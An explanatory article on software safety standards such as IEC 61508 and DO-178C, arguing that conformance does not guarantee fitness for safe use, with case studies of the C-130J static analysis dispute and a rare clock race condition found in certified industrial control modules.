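# Conformance to Software Safety Standards and Fitness for Safe Use

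## What software safety standards require and what they leave open

A software safety standard is a published set of requirements for building and checking software that could injure or kill people if it went wrong. Such software runs in aircraft flight controls, car brakes, railway signals and the shutdown systems of chemical plants. Aviation uses DO-178C, the car industry uses ISO 26262, and European railways use EN 50128. IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers most other fields, and several industries have derived their own standards from it. A developer who meets a standard's requirements can claim *conformance* to it, usually after an independent assessor has examined the work. When a law sets the requirements, the usual word is *compliance*.

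Customers, regulators and the public care about *fitness for safe use*, which is different from conformance. A system is fit for safe use if it keeps the risk of harm acceptably low in its real setting and with its real users. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Graydon and Holloway observed that people commonly infer this fitness from conformance, mostly without saying so, and that little is known about whether the standards work.

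### Why software is hard to certify

Most safety engineering developed around parts that wear out, such as relay contacts that burn and valve seats that corrode. An engineer with records of thousands of similar relays can estimate how many will fail next year. Software does not wear out. If an unchanged program fails after ten years, the fault was there when it was installed, but no earlier inputs had triggered it. Ron Bell, who chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety, distinguished physical faults, such as wear, from *systematic* faults, which people introduce when they specify or design a system, a category that includes all software faults.

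Adding a spare, the usual remedy for unreliable parts, does little for software because two copies of one program contain the same fault and fail on the same input. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warns in its guidance on control systems that identical processors checking one another are extremely vulnerable to such common failures. It recommends using different technology or different software in each channel.

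Systematic faults are also hard to predict. A new program has no older copies from which to estimate a failure rate, and its developers would remove any faults they knew about. Testing can measure how often a program fails, but practical testing cannot confirm failure rates as low as those needed for safety. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, gave this as the reason standards concentrate on how people develop software and require much less of the finished program.

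### IEC 61508: from hazards to tables of methods

Under IEC 61508, analysts identify the equipment's hazards before anyone writes code. They estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, and compare that risk with a tolerable level. Safety functions must then reduce the risk to that level. In an introduction to the standard (IEC, 2005), the example is an interlock that prevents a machine with a rotating blade from running while its covers are open. The analysis determines what the interlock must do and, separately, how dependably it must do it.

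The second statement is a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that runs continuously or is needed more than once a year, each SIL corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Target rate of dangerous failure, per hour | Average running time per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
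| SIL 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to just under 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | from 10⁻⁹ to just under 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |

If analysis of a blade guard showed that dangerous failures must stay below five in ten million hours, the guard would need SIL 2. Nobody may claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system, however good its design.

The software has the same SIL as the function it serves. Part 3 of the standard sets out a life cycle, from the safety requirements through design, coding and testing to later modification. For each stage, tables list *techniques and measures* and grade each one by SIL, for instance as "highly recommended". These grades are not binding. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, allows developers to substitute other techniques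 that meet the spirit of the standard, provided the assessor finds them appropriate.

Rigour and independence also rise with the SIL. For SIL 1 and SIL 2, an advisory annex suggests a minimum grade of rigour that includes field trials and testing based on judgement. For SIL 3, it suggests methods with objective acceptance criteria where they exist, such as tests with a measure of coverage. For SIL 4, it suggests the highest rigour available, up to formal proof. An independent person may assess SIL 1 software, but SIL 4 calls for an independent organisation, which may belong to the same large company if its management and resources are separate.

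The standard contains target rates and recommended methods, and much depends on how they are connected. For hardware, engineers put component failure rates into a model of the system and compare the result with the target. For software there is no such calculation. In the guidance volume (IEC, 2010), one annex computes probabilities of hardware failure, while the annex on software works through examples of choosing methods from the tables.

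The IEC acknowledges the gap. In an answer reprinted by the controls manufacturer Omron as *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, it explains that a numerical demonstration of the target is in general possible only for random hardware failures. Assessors generally have to judge the measures against software faults qualitatively. The IEC still considers the numbers useful as a framework for comparing levels of achievement. The link between SIL 3 and its list of methods is therefore the opinion of experienced engineers that more demanding methods leave fewer dangerous faults. That opinion is plausible, but the tables don't give the number of failures each technique prevents, and there is no rule for combining techniques to reach 10⁻⁷. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly point out in *Software Safety Arguments* that the gap often persists in service as well, because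 failure data are commercially sensitive and investigators find it hard to detect software failures in accidents. "SIL 3 software" therefore means software developed by the methods for SIL 3, not software with a measured failure rate.

The 2010 second edition of IEC 61508 remains in force. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC (2026) lists changes that include more detailed requirements on people's competence and a clarification of how the scope treats artificial intelligence. The draft of the new software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the annex for selecting techniques and measures.

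### DO-178C: levels, objectives and traces

DO-178C bases its requirements on the consequences of failure and sets no target failure rate for the software. A safety assessment of the aircraft, governed by other standards, assigns each piece of software a level according to whether the effects of its failure could be catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or none (E). The level determines which *objectives* the developer must meet and how many of them need independent checking. Each objective is a required result, such as a review showing that the software requirements satisfy the system requirements, and developers may agree with the certifiers on other ways of reaching it.

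The standards rely heavily on two ideas. The first is traceability, which means that developers must be able to follow each system requirement down through more detailed requirements to the code and the tests, and back up again. This exposes missing functions, where a requirement has no code, and functions nobody asked for, where code has no requirement.

The developer also measures test coverage by writing tests from the requirements, running them, and recording how much of the code they execute. At level C the tests must execute every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels carry weight and the pilot has pulled the lever. Three tests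 suffice: both conditions true, only the first false, and only the second false. Code that the tests never reach indicates a missing test, a missing requirement, or leftover code that should be removed.

The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts conformance with DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software complies with the airworthiness rules. But Graydon and Holloway note that none of the standard's objectives directly measures the software's contribution to safety, or even its correctness. Each objective concerns something an assessor can check, such as whether a review was completed or the degree of coverage achieved, and the assessor infers correctness and contribution to safety from these checks.

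### Correct code, dangerous machine

Software is *correct* if it does what its specification states. It is *safe* only if it causes no unacceptable harm in use, which depends on the specification as much as on the code.

A hypothetical vegetable slicer has a hinged cover over its blade. The analyst records one hazard, a hand touching the moving blade, and writes one requirement: the motor shall run if and only if the start switch is on and the cover is closed. One line of code implements it. The tester tries all four combinations of the two inputs, which is more than even level A coverage would require, and the motor behaves as required each time. The line traces to the requirement, and a reviewer from another department signs the record.

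A carrot jams in the outlet chute. The operator lifts the cover, which stops the blade, then walks round and reaches up the chute to free the carrot. A colleague notices the open cover and shuts it. The start switch is still on, so the blade restarts.

The program did what its original requirement specified, so its defect is a *requirements fault*. To fix it, the requirements must also state that once the cover has opened, the motor stays off until someone presses start again. Testing against the original requirement would not have shown that this one was needed.

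IEC 61508 requires developers to determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances. A helpful colleague is foreseeable, so one could argue that the analyst did not conform to the standard. That argument is fair for a slicer, because machine designers know unexpected restarts well and a competent assessor would ask about them. But the outcome still depends on whether somebody imagined the situation, and for a novel system there may be no past accidents to prompt the question.

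Standards differ in how much safety analysis they cover. DO-178C excludes it and assumes that sound requirements have been produced elsewhere. ISO 26262 includes a hazard assessment, but limits it to failures of individual electrical and electronic items. For example, it would govern how a manufacturer builds electronic stability control, but not whether the manufacturer fits it at all, a decision that Graydon and Holloway think might matter more for safety. They also cite some evidence that faults in requirements are a bigger problem than faults in code. Standards emphasize correctness partly so that programmers do not have to be safety experts.

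Even a standard that requires hazard analysis can leave later steps optional. *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards* (Ladkin, 2019) examines how the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 treats deliberate attack. The standard requires developers to identify hazards from foreseeable malevolent action, but it only recommends that they analyse the threats and specify security requirements, and it does not oblige them to fulfil those requirements in the system they deliver. The third edition keeps security within the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to other documents for the rest.

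### Three kinds of evidence, and the safety case

Three kinds of evidence can help an assessor judge whether software is safe. *Process evidence* shows how the software was developed, and includes review records, coding rules and staff qualifications. *Product evidence* comes from testing the finished software, from static analysis (examining the code for faults without running it) or from mathematical proof. *Field evidence* consists of failures, incidents and accidents over a known amount of use.

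Weaver and his colleagues give most weight to what they call direct evidence, which addresses the safety goal itself. If a late output would be dangerous, an analysis of the longest time the code can take to run is direct evidence that the output will arrive in time. Records showing that the analysts were competent and analysed the version now installed are backing evidence, which makes the analysis credible but could not replace it. Service history can reinforce a claim when the direct evidence is too weak for the required level of safety. Weaver and his colleagues also warn that two pieces of evidence that each cover half of a safety goal may not cover all of it, because both could cover the same half.

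Process evidence is the easiest kind to collect and to overrate. Ladkin illustrates this with "formal methods", the use of mathematical logic to specify and check software, which IEC 61508 highly recommends for the most critical programs. Suppose a company gives the task to a summer intern, who uses a theorem prover to prove that the design fulfils the requirements. The company could arguably say it had used formal methods, but the intern may have misread the requirements or misused the tool, and the engineers may since have changed the design. Ladkin proposed asking developers for specific results instead, such as a demonstration that errors like division by zero cannot cause a dangerous failure.

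Field evidence can also mislead, because a component with a good record in one machine may receive quite different inputs in another. IEC 61508 accepts such records under the heading "proven in use", but Ladkin calls this a problematic area in which assessors' practice often departs from the science.

A *safety case* brings the evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Weaver and his colleagues lay one out as a tree. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. The claims below it are that the safety requirements are valid, that every identified hazard is acceptably rare, and that developers have traced the requirements through all stages of the work. These claims branch into smaller ones until a test, an analysis or a record can support each. For a hazard that software might cause, the argument must show that the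 software cannot produce the dangerous behaviour, that it will do so rarely enough, or that something else will detect and handle it.

For the slicer, a safety case with this structure would have explicitly stated "the safety requirements are valid" as a claim that needed support. Testing the code could not have provided that support. Whether anyone would have challenged weak support depends on who read the case. Some standards require a safety case, while DO-178C requires a summary of what the developer accomplished.

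### The argument that conformance is not enough

Fusani and Lami (2014) argued in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* that a product declared conformant is "not necessarily, only on the basis of such statement, fit for safe use". Both worked at Italy's National Research Council in Pisa, at a centre that assesses companies' development processes and helps write standards.

Their main reason is that the standards mostly prescribe processes, and no one has established in measurable terms how a process determines the product. Conformance could establish fitness only if someone knew how much less dangerous a program becomes when its developers adopt a particular form of review or testing. Some of the standards themselves describe working this out as unfeasible. Fusani and Lami rely here on a 2006 survey that ended in a list of research questions, all still open eight years later.

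They add reasons drawn from how people write and use standards. Vendors, service providers and system integrators fill most seats on the standards committees, and end users have none. Some clauses are ambiguous, and some standards give little guidance on how extensively a developer must apply a technique to conform. Managers tend to value conformance as a selling point, and engineers may write the documents afterwards for the inspectors. Assessors interpret the requirements in their own ways, so even the finding of conformance is partly subjective. A certificate records that inspections and test results met the certifying body's mostly qualitative criteria, though buyers may read more into it.

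The argument about prediction is strong, because nobody has produced the missing relationship. The examples from practice are weaker evidence, because confidentiality agreements kept them vague and most concern stalled projects and confused interpretations. One describes different readings of "SIL 0", which led developers to treat safety-related software as only a matter of quality. By the paper's account, only one example, a failed European train project, involved a conformant product that proved unfit, and the harm reported there is financial. The paper concludes that there is little hope of determining fitness for safe use at delivery, so putting the product into service amounts to an unplanned experiment. It suggests that better standards could make that experiment much cheaper.

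### What standards plausibly achieve

A standard can improve software even if no one can calculate by how much. Most obviously, it can prevent mistakes that have already caused trouble. If a team loses track of which version of a program it tested, it cannot rely on the test results to judge the version it ships. A standard that requires version control prevents that error. This benefit is greatest where new systems resemble old ones. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a rule against most backward jumps in a program, which may have helped people writing in assembly language but makes no sense in most modern languages.

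Standards may also make developers more competent, because those who have to meet a requirement learn how to meet it. They may also keep suppliers who lack the skill or patience to do so out of the market. Several participants in a 2014 workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without standards. If they are right, standards mainly benefit other teams, and a study of excellent firms could easily miss that benefit.

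A standard also gives an assessor leverage. An assessor who can refuse a certificate can press for a safer design, a better tool or more analysis, and the developer has a commercial reason to listen. This can work even if the standard's text is imperfect, as long as the assessor can recognise a dangerous system, but it works badly if the assessor checks only that the documents exist.

None of this contradicts Fusani and Lami. A standard might halve the number of dangerous faults across an industry and still leave a buyer unsure about a particular certified product, because the buyer cannot tell from the average improvement which products still contain a dangerous fault. The case for standards supports requiring conformance, but gives much less support to requiring nothing else.

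### Why conformance matters in law

Regulators cannot wait for the research. British law requires those who create risks at work to reduce them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The phrase contains no engineering detail, so inspectors use published standards as a concrete benchmark for a plant.

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003) defines "good practice" as standards for controlling risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when applied appropriately to a relevant case. Inspectors expect it as a minimum. A company that prefers another approach must assure HSE that the risks are no greater than they would be under good practice. Conformance alone can be enough to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, but it may not be when an accident could harm many people and the standard does not fully cover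 the circumstances. In those cases, the company must consider which further measures would help and adopt those that are reasonably practicable.

HSE's approved codes of practice have the strongest legal status available, which international standards lack. A company that follows such a code has done enough to comply with the law on the matters it covers, and one that ignores it must prove that it complied in some other way. IEC standards belong to a broader group of sources that HSE *may* recognise.

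In practice, according to Ladkin, HSE has used conformance with IEC 61508 since the late 1990s to help decide whether to bring enforcement action after a programmable system has harmed someone. He relies on what HSE officers told him and other specialists. One officer put it in writing, but Ladkin could not trace the archived message. Two HSE documents support his account. *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites, names BS EN 61511, the process industries' counterpart of IEC 61508, as relevant good practice. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, also for inspectors, describes such good practice, including recognised standards, as the minimum for compliance.

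A manufacturer therefore has strong reasons to conform, whatever the research shows. Conformance helps sell the product, answers an inspector's first question and supports a defence if someone is hurt. However, although HSE staff contributed to the meetings behind The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, a footnote in the guide says that their participation does not commit any inspector to accept such an assessment as sufficient evidence that software is safe. In a disputed case, a court makes the final judgement on whether risks were as low as reasonably practicable.

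## The Hercules C-130J: aircraft software examined a second time

A buyer who wants more than conformance can pay someone else to examine the software again. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MoD) did this in the 1990s for a new version of the Hercules transport aircraft. The software's developers were already working to DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C. Some engineers later cited the results as evidence that the standard's most demanding tests achieve little. One of the analysis's leaders replied that the results could not support that conclusion.

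### A civil certificate for a military aircraft

Lockheed Martin developed the C-130J at its own expense, keeping the Hercules airframe but fitting new engines, propellers and digital avionics. The Royal Air Force (RAF) was the launch customer, and Lockheed Martin (2001) announced the delivery of the last of the RAF's 25 aircraft in June 2001. Warwick reported in *Flight International* in 1995 that customers had agreed to accept civil certification instead of military qualification as the basis for airworthiness. The aircraft had almost 600,000 lines of code. Lockheed Martin was designing the new software to DO-178 and intended to show that the military software it bought off the shelf was equivalent.

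The MoD also wanted its own evidence. Granville and Harrison (1998) explained in *Use of Static Code Analysis to Support the Safety Certification of Airborne Software* that the ministry decided on a detailed third-party assessment by static analysis because the aircraft contained many safety-critical software systems. Dewi Daniels, who led one of the teams at Lloyd's Register, described the arrangements in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), a thread on an engineers' mailing list. Lloyd's Register headed the project and shared the software about equally with a second company, Aerosystems International. To limit the cost, the two companies examined only software at Levels A and B, whose failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects.

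### What the analysts did

Andy German led a group at the defence technology company QinetiQ that advised the MoD on certifying large aircraft. He described the methods in "Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned", an article in the US defence software journal CrossTalk (2003).

Control flow analysis maps the order in which the parts of a program can run, exposing unreachable code and loops that might never end. Data flow analysis follows each variable and looks for any path on which the program reads it before setting it. Information flow analysis identifies which inputs can affect each output, and an analyst compares the result with the specification. The comparison would show, for example, that a fuel warning meant to depend on both tanks depends on only one.

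Semantic analysis goes further and costs the most per anomaly found. For each path through a section of code, the tool works out the conditions that lead down that path and expresses the outputs as formulas in the inputs. An analyst must then check the formulas against the specification. Daniels (2014), in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, recalled using MALPAS, a tool of this kind, on programs in Ada, C and assembler. MALPAS had no equivalent of C's pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), so analysts first had to rewrite C code without them.

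Even with these tools, people reading the code found about 60 percent of the anomalies, according to German. He put the average cost of analysing an aircraft's software this way after its development at less than $13 million, or under 0.4 percent of the aircraft's development cost. Static analysis cannot show that the requirements were right, German warned, so it would have passed the vegetable slicer.

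A fault from the C-130J's development shows how data flow analysis can find an error that testing misses. *Correctness By Construction* (Peter Amey, 2002) gives a simplified version. A function decided whether to ring an alarm bell for each of three kinds of alert. The programmer had written "yes" for a warning and "no" for an advisory, but forgot the third kind, a caution. When a caution arrived, the function returned whatever value was in memory. Most leftover values count as "yes", which was the correct answer, so the function nearly always behaved properly. A week of testing failed to locate the fault. The developers then converted the module to SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for analysis, and its checking tool found the fault in 20 minutes. Amey worked for Praxis Critical Systems, the company behind SPARK, and had a commercial interest in the story, but anyone can check the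 logic of the example.

### Anomalies by language and by level

German reported the results as anomalies per thousand lines of code but did not define "anomaly". According to Daniels, the analysts used about seven categories of anomaly. The most serious was a defect that could cause a catastrophic failure, and the least serious included spelling mistakes in documents.

| Language | Worst program | Average | Best program |
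|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (automatically generated) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (automatically generated) |
| PL/M | – | 20 | – |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK Ada | – | 4 | – |

About 1 percent of the anomalies had safety implications. In an Ada program of 100,000 lines with the average anomaly rate, the analysts would have recorded 2,500 anomalies. If the same share held, about 25 of them would have had safety implications.

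The article's text never names the C-130J, although its references include a paper on the aircraft's static analysis. German wrote of "assessments" in the plural, so some of the figures may come from other aircraft. Daniels identified the C-130J as the project in the article and recognised both the worst C program and the SPARK program as its software.

German also compared Level A software with Level B software and found no discernible difference in their anomaly rates. He concluded that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds. He did not give the rates for the two levels or the number of programs he compared.

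### The extra tests at Level A

The comparison mattered because Level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which is expensive, in addition to the *decision coverage* required at Level B. Decision coverage checks only that each decision comes out both true and false.

A third condition shows what the addition can catch. Suppose the reverse-thrust program reads a separate weight sensor on each side of the landing gear, and weight on either side is enough: *lever and (left or right)*. Two tests achieve decision coverage, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. If the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", both sides would have to carry weight. The program would still pass both tests, and the fault would appear when a crosswind landing put one side down first.

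MC/DC needs four tests.

| Test | Lever pulled | Weight on left | Weight on right | Reverse thrust should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | allowed |
| 2 | no | yes | no | blocked |
| 3 | yes | no | no | blocked |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | allowed |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the left sensor, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right sensor. The correct outcome changes within each pair, so the tests show that each condition affects the outcome. The mistyped program fails test 1 because it blocks reverse thrust when only the left side carries weight.

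Testing every combination would take eight tests here, because a decision with *n* independent conditions has 2ⁿ combinations. MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) includes an exercise on a decision with 36 inputs. Trying every combination at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

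Roderick Chapman, in *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, described MC/DC testing as extremely expensive, hard on staff morale and often a bottleneck, because it depends on having the real target hardware. Amey repeated a common estimate that Level A software costs five times as much as non-critical software, with much of the difference due to MC/DC. If Level A code still had as many anomalies as Level B code, manufacturers seemed to be getting very little for the extra money. Amey had reported the same result a year before German's article, and thought it raised questions about whether MC/DC worked.

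The alarm-bell function shows that such doubts are reasonable. Each of its decisions has a single condition, so three tests, one for each kind of alert, achieve full MC/DC, and all three would usually pass.

### The objection from inside the analysis

In November 2019, Martyn Thomas wrote in *Thorough Test Suite?* that software could pass MC/DC testing and still have a very high density of defects. He said that both theory and an analysis from Boscombe Down, the military airfield where German's group worked, showed this. Daniels replied the same day that the analysis was flawed.

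Daniels objected mainly that, because the schedule was tight, the MoD's analysts had examined the code before its developers had tested it. The anomalies therefore included faults that verification under DO-178B might have removed later. He also objected to the counting, since a total that includes spelling mistakes is a poor measure of how dangerous a program is.

Daniels had personally analysed the worst program, which had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its design did not match the requirements, and its code did not match the design. He heard afterwards that the supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had given the coding to a single contractor. The Designated Engineering Representative, an engineer who approves work on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rejected the program, and Lockheed replaced it with another supplier's product. The highest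 anomaly rate in German's table therefore comes from software that failed to conform.

Thomas accepted the criticism. He asked why German had drawn such conclusions from poor data and whether the journal should withdraw the article and publish a correction, adding that "it certainly misled me". Chapman (2019), who had been involved in the aircraft's mission computer through Praxis, asked more precisely whether all the code had been untested or only the part that Lloyd's Register examined, and whether those were the systems German had compared. Daniels then qualified the first claim, saying that some of the software might have completed DO-178B verification but most had not. He did not say which programs German had used to compare the two levels. Daniels had raised the same objections years earlier on another mailing list and had tried to contact German, but got no answer.

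Praxis had given a different account. Amey wrote that the code Aerosystems examined had already met Level A, and the Praxis Critical Systems brochure *SPARK* placed the analysis after the aircraft's certification. Both said the analysts had found significant errors affecting safety in Level A code. If that account were right for most of the software, German's conclusion would be much stronger.

The dates mostly support Daniels. He dated the Lloyd's Register work to 1995 in one message and to about 1996 in another. The C-130J first flew on 5 April 1996, as Warwick reported, and the FAA certified it in 1998. At least half of the analysis therefore began well before certification. Amey could still be right about some of the Aerosystems half, because developers can finish verifying one program long before the whole aircraft is certified. Nobody in the dispute listed how far each program had got.

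All the witnesses had a stake in the matter. Praxis sold an alternative to conventional coding, and Daniels had spent six months at Lockheed helping to write the aircraft's software safety case. He was also recalling events from more than twenty years earlier. But he had helped to develop SPARK's checking tool and later worked for Praxis, so he had no obvious motive for playing down static analysis.

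The figures also suggest that much of the code was unfinished. Ladkin (2005) reported that four specialists, including Thomas and Amey, agreed that good practice delivers software with less than one defect per thousand lines. Even the SPARK program had four anomalies per thousand, and the average Ada program had 25. Either the delivered software was far below the standard of good practice, or the analysts were counting something other than defects in delivered software. German also reported surprising amounts of dead code at Levels A and B, which should be rare once developers have finished measuring test coverage.

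### What the comparison of levels can show

If most of the Level A programs had not yet gone through MC/DC testing, their anomaly rates are no evidence of what that testing achieves. German might have based his comparison on the minority that had finished, but nothing in his article suggests that he separated them from the rest.

The comparison would have been flawed even if verification had been complete, because the total number of anomalies is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a program has 25 anomalies per thousand lines, 1 percent of them safety-related. If Level A testing removed half of the safety-related anomalies and no others, the total rate would fall only from 25 to 24.875, a difference that an analyst comparing a few dozen programs would not notice. A fair test would count the serious categories of anomaly separately, in code that had completed verification at each level.

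MC/DC also adds to decision coverage less often than its cost suggests. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduced a count of the logical expressions in five units from Level A aircraft systems. Of 20,256 expressions, 16,491 contained only one condition, where MC/DC requires nothing more than decision coverage. The extra requirement therefore affected fewer than one expression in five. Its benefit was probably modest and could not have been detected in German's data.

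Better evidence comes from a much smaller study, *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000), which tested about 6,000 lines of C that controlled a scientific satellite's orientation. Dupuy and Leveson first ran tests based on the specification, then measured which code those tests had missed and added tests until they reached MC/DC. The second stage uncovered important errors. In one, programmers had changed how the software recorded whether the solar paddles were open but had not updated every part of the code, so the controller used the wrong physical model of the satellite. The two models were similar enough that the earlier tests had not revealed the mistake. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 percent of the total testing time.

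The study supports coverage analysis more strongly than it supports the step from Level B to Level A. Decision coverage could also have revealed the paddle error. Only MC/DC revealed one other problem, which Dupuy and Leveson judged would have done no damage. They acknowledged that a single program is not enough to answer the question. Still, they knew which tests had run before each error was found, and the C-130J figures don't include that information.

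The C-130J affair and Daniels's objections therefore leave open whether DO-178B works well. An assessor rejected the worst program, which was plainly unfit, and this counts slightly in the standard's favour. But Daniels does not say whether the independent analysis contributed to that decision. To learn which defects remain after certification, analysts would need to examine software that has already passed, as others have since done with industrial equipment.

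### What remains of the language comparison

Daniels accepted German's ranking of the languages. The SPARK program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program, which had fewer than the average C program. Automatically generated code also had fewer anomalies than handwritten code. Counting trivial anomalies would not produce this order unless programmers in some languages wrote sloppier documents.

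The differences in error rate between the languages are less regular than the vendor claimed. According to Amey, SPARK code had a tenth of the errors in Ada code, which had a tenth of those in C. In German's table, the SPARK rate is about a sixth of the average Ada rate, and the average Ada rate is anywhere from about a seventh of the C rate to roughly equal to it. The SPARK figure comes from only one program.

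It is also hard to say how much of the difference the languages caused. Mike Ellims (2019), in the same thread, asked whether SPARK was better or its users were better programmers. Chris Hills (2019) pointed out that colleges teach Ada as part of engineering reliable systems, whereas C comes with an ethos of trusting the programmer. Hills expected C's defect rate to move towards Ada's if people taught and used C with the same discipline.

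The SPARK program, which ran the mission computer, had other advantages. Lockheed wrote the mission computer's requirements as precise tables relating inputs to outputs, and the developers ran SPARK's data flow and information flow checks before compiling and testing the code. They had therefore already removed many of the faults that the MoD's analysts later looked for. Finding faults early is a benefit of the method, but it biases the comparison in SPARK's favor, because programs in other languages might have had most of their faults removed later, in testing.

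German's advice to avoid C in safety-critical software and use a safe subset of Ada is therefore reasonable, but his data cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the care taken in developing the software. The best C program, which a tool generated, had half as many anomalies per thousand lines as the average Ada program.

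## A certified industrial control module: rare faults and the limits of testing

Robert Stroud works at Adelard, a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical software. In his May 2026 talk, *Experience with static analysis*, he described the faults that analysis tools find in systems already certified to a high level of safety integrity (Stroud, 2026).

Stroud's main example was a set of input/output modules from a mature, widely used process automation system. Such modules pass readings from a plant's sensors to its controllers and carry commands back to valves and motors. The work appears to come from a project for EDF, which runs nuclear power stations in Britain. In *Workshop at SSS’26*, the notice for an earlier session by Stroud and an EDF engineer, the consultancy Adelard says the session draws on its work with EDF on nuclear control software.

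### From 2,462 findings to eight

Programmers first wrote the modules' software in assembly language, and engineers later reconstructed it in C. The analysts ran Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial static analysis tool, on the C code to look for eight kinds of defect, including division by zero, access beyond the end of an array and variables with no initial value. The tool produced 2,462 findings in 165,785 lines, or 14.85 per thousand.

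Most of these findings did not matter. Analysts have to "sentence" each finding, which means deciding whether it is a real defect, what effects it could have and what to do about it.

| Step | What remained | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tool | Raw findings | 2,462 |
| Triage | Significant findings | 95 |
| Consolidation | Separate issues | 13 |
| Recommendation | Significant issues | 8 |

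Triage removed 96 percent of the findings. Consolidation merged related findings, since one badly protected variable can trigger a warning wherever the program uses it. Stroud stressed that people must do this work by hand. Outside analysts also need the supplier's help, because they know less about the product. The final count therefore depends on the analysts' judgement as well as the code.

Eight issues in 120,499 lines is 0.07 per thousand, or 0.05 using the original line count. Stroud does not explain in the slides why the count fell. Stroud quoted John McDermid and Tim Kelly's view that one fault per thousand lines is world class and fewer than 0.1 is exceptional. MathWorks, which makes the tool, presents the 0.07 figure as a success in *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace*.

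The software was very good by that measure. But the raw rate was more than 200 times the final one, so 0.07 is not comparable with the C-130J anomaly rates, which included spelling mistakes. The figure also excludes requirements faults and anything else the tool cannot detect.

Six of the eight issues were *race conditions*, faults in which the result depends on the exact timing of two activities that share data. Three affected diagnostics or their timestamps, one affected timing measurements, and two affected "redundant configuration", which presumably concerns modules that back each other up. The other two issues were a counter that could overflow and invalid diagnostic requests that could return arbitrary data.

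### The clock fault

Stroud explained one race condition in detail. It occurs in a timer that checks whether a set period has passed. Each time the program reaches this code, it does one of three things:

1. If the timer is not running, the program copies the clock into a variable, the start time, and marks the timer as running.
2. If the timer is running, the program adds the set period to the start time. If the clock has passed that total, the program takes some action, which Stroud's example leaves blank.
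3. If the clock has not passed the total, the program stops the timer.

The fault is in how the processor copies the clock. The clock counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number, but the processor handles only 16 bits at a time, so it copies the lower half first and then the upper half. The clock can tick between the two copies. A person reading a digital clock could make the same mistake by writing down the minutes at 9:59 and the hour at 10:00, which would give 10:59.

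| Moment | Clock (ms) | Stored start time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 65,535 | 0 |
| After copying the lower half | 65,535 | 65,535 |
| After the clock ticks | 65,536 | 65,535 |
| After copying the upper half | 65,536 | 131,071 |

The stored start time is now more than a minute ahead of the real time. At the next check, the total will be too high by the same amount. In the code as Stroud showed it, the program would then skip the action, even if it was due, and stop the timer.

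The error requires the lower half of the clock to roll over in the 100 nanoseconds between the two copying instructions. The lower half rolls over once every 65,536 milliseconds, so the probability that a reading at a random moment goes wrong is

100 ns ÷ 65,536,000,000 ns ≈ 1.526 × 10⁻⁹.

Stroud assumed one reading per second. At that rate, an error occurs on average once every 655,360,000 seconds, or about 20.8 years. A plant with 60 modules would have an error about every four months.

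These figures depend on how often the program reads the clock and on the readings being random. With ten readings per second, a single module would go wrong about once every two years. If the program always read the clock at the same point in its tick, the error might never occur or might occur far more often.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the fault. A six-month test of one module has about a 2.4 percent chance of triggering it, and the tester would also have to notice a single wrong time. The fault is easy to fix once found. For example, the program could read the clock twice and accept the value only if both readings agree.

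### How much the fault matters

Stroud's slides don't state the modules' SIL or the harm each fault could cause. Stroud used SIL 2 to illustrate how rare dangerous failures should be, and MathWorks says EDF typically uses Bug Finder for the middle of three nuclear safety classes, which roughly corresponds to SIL 2. SIL 2 is therefore a reasonable guess.

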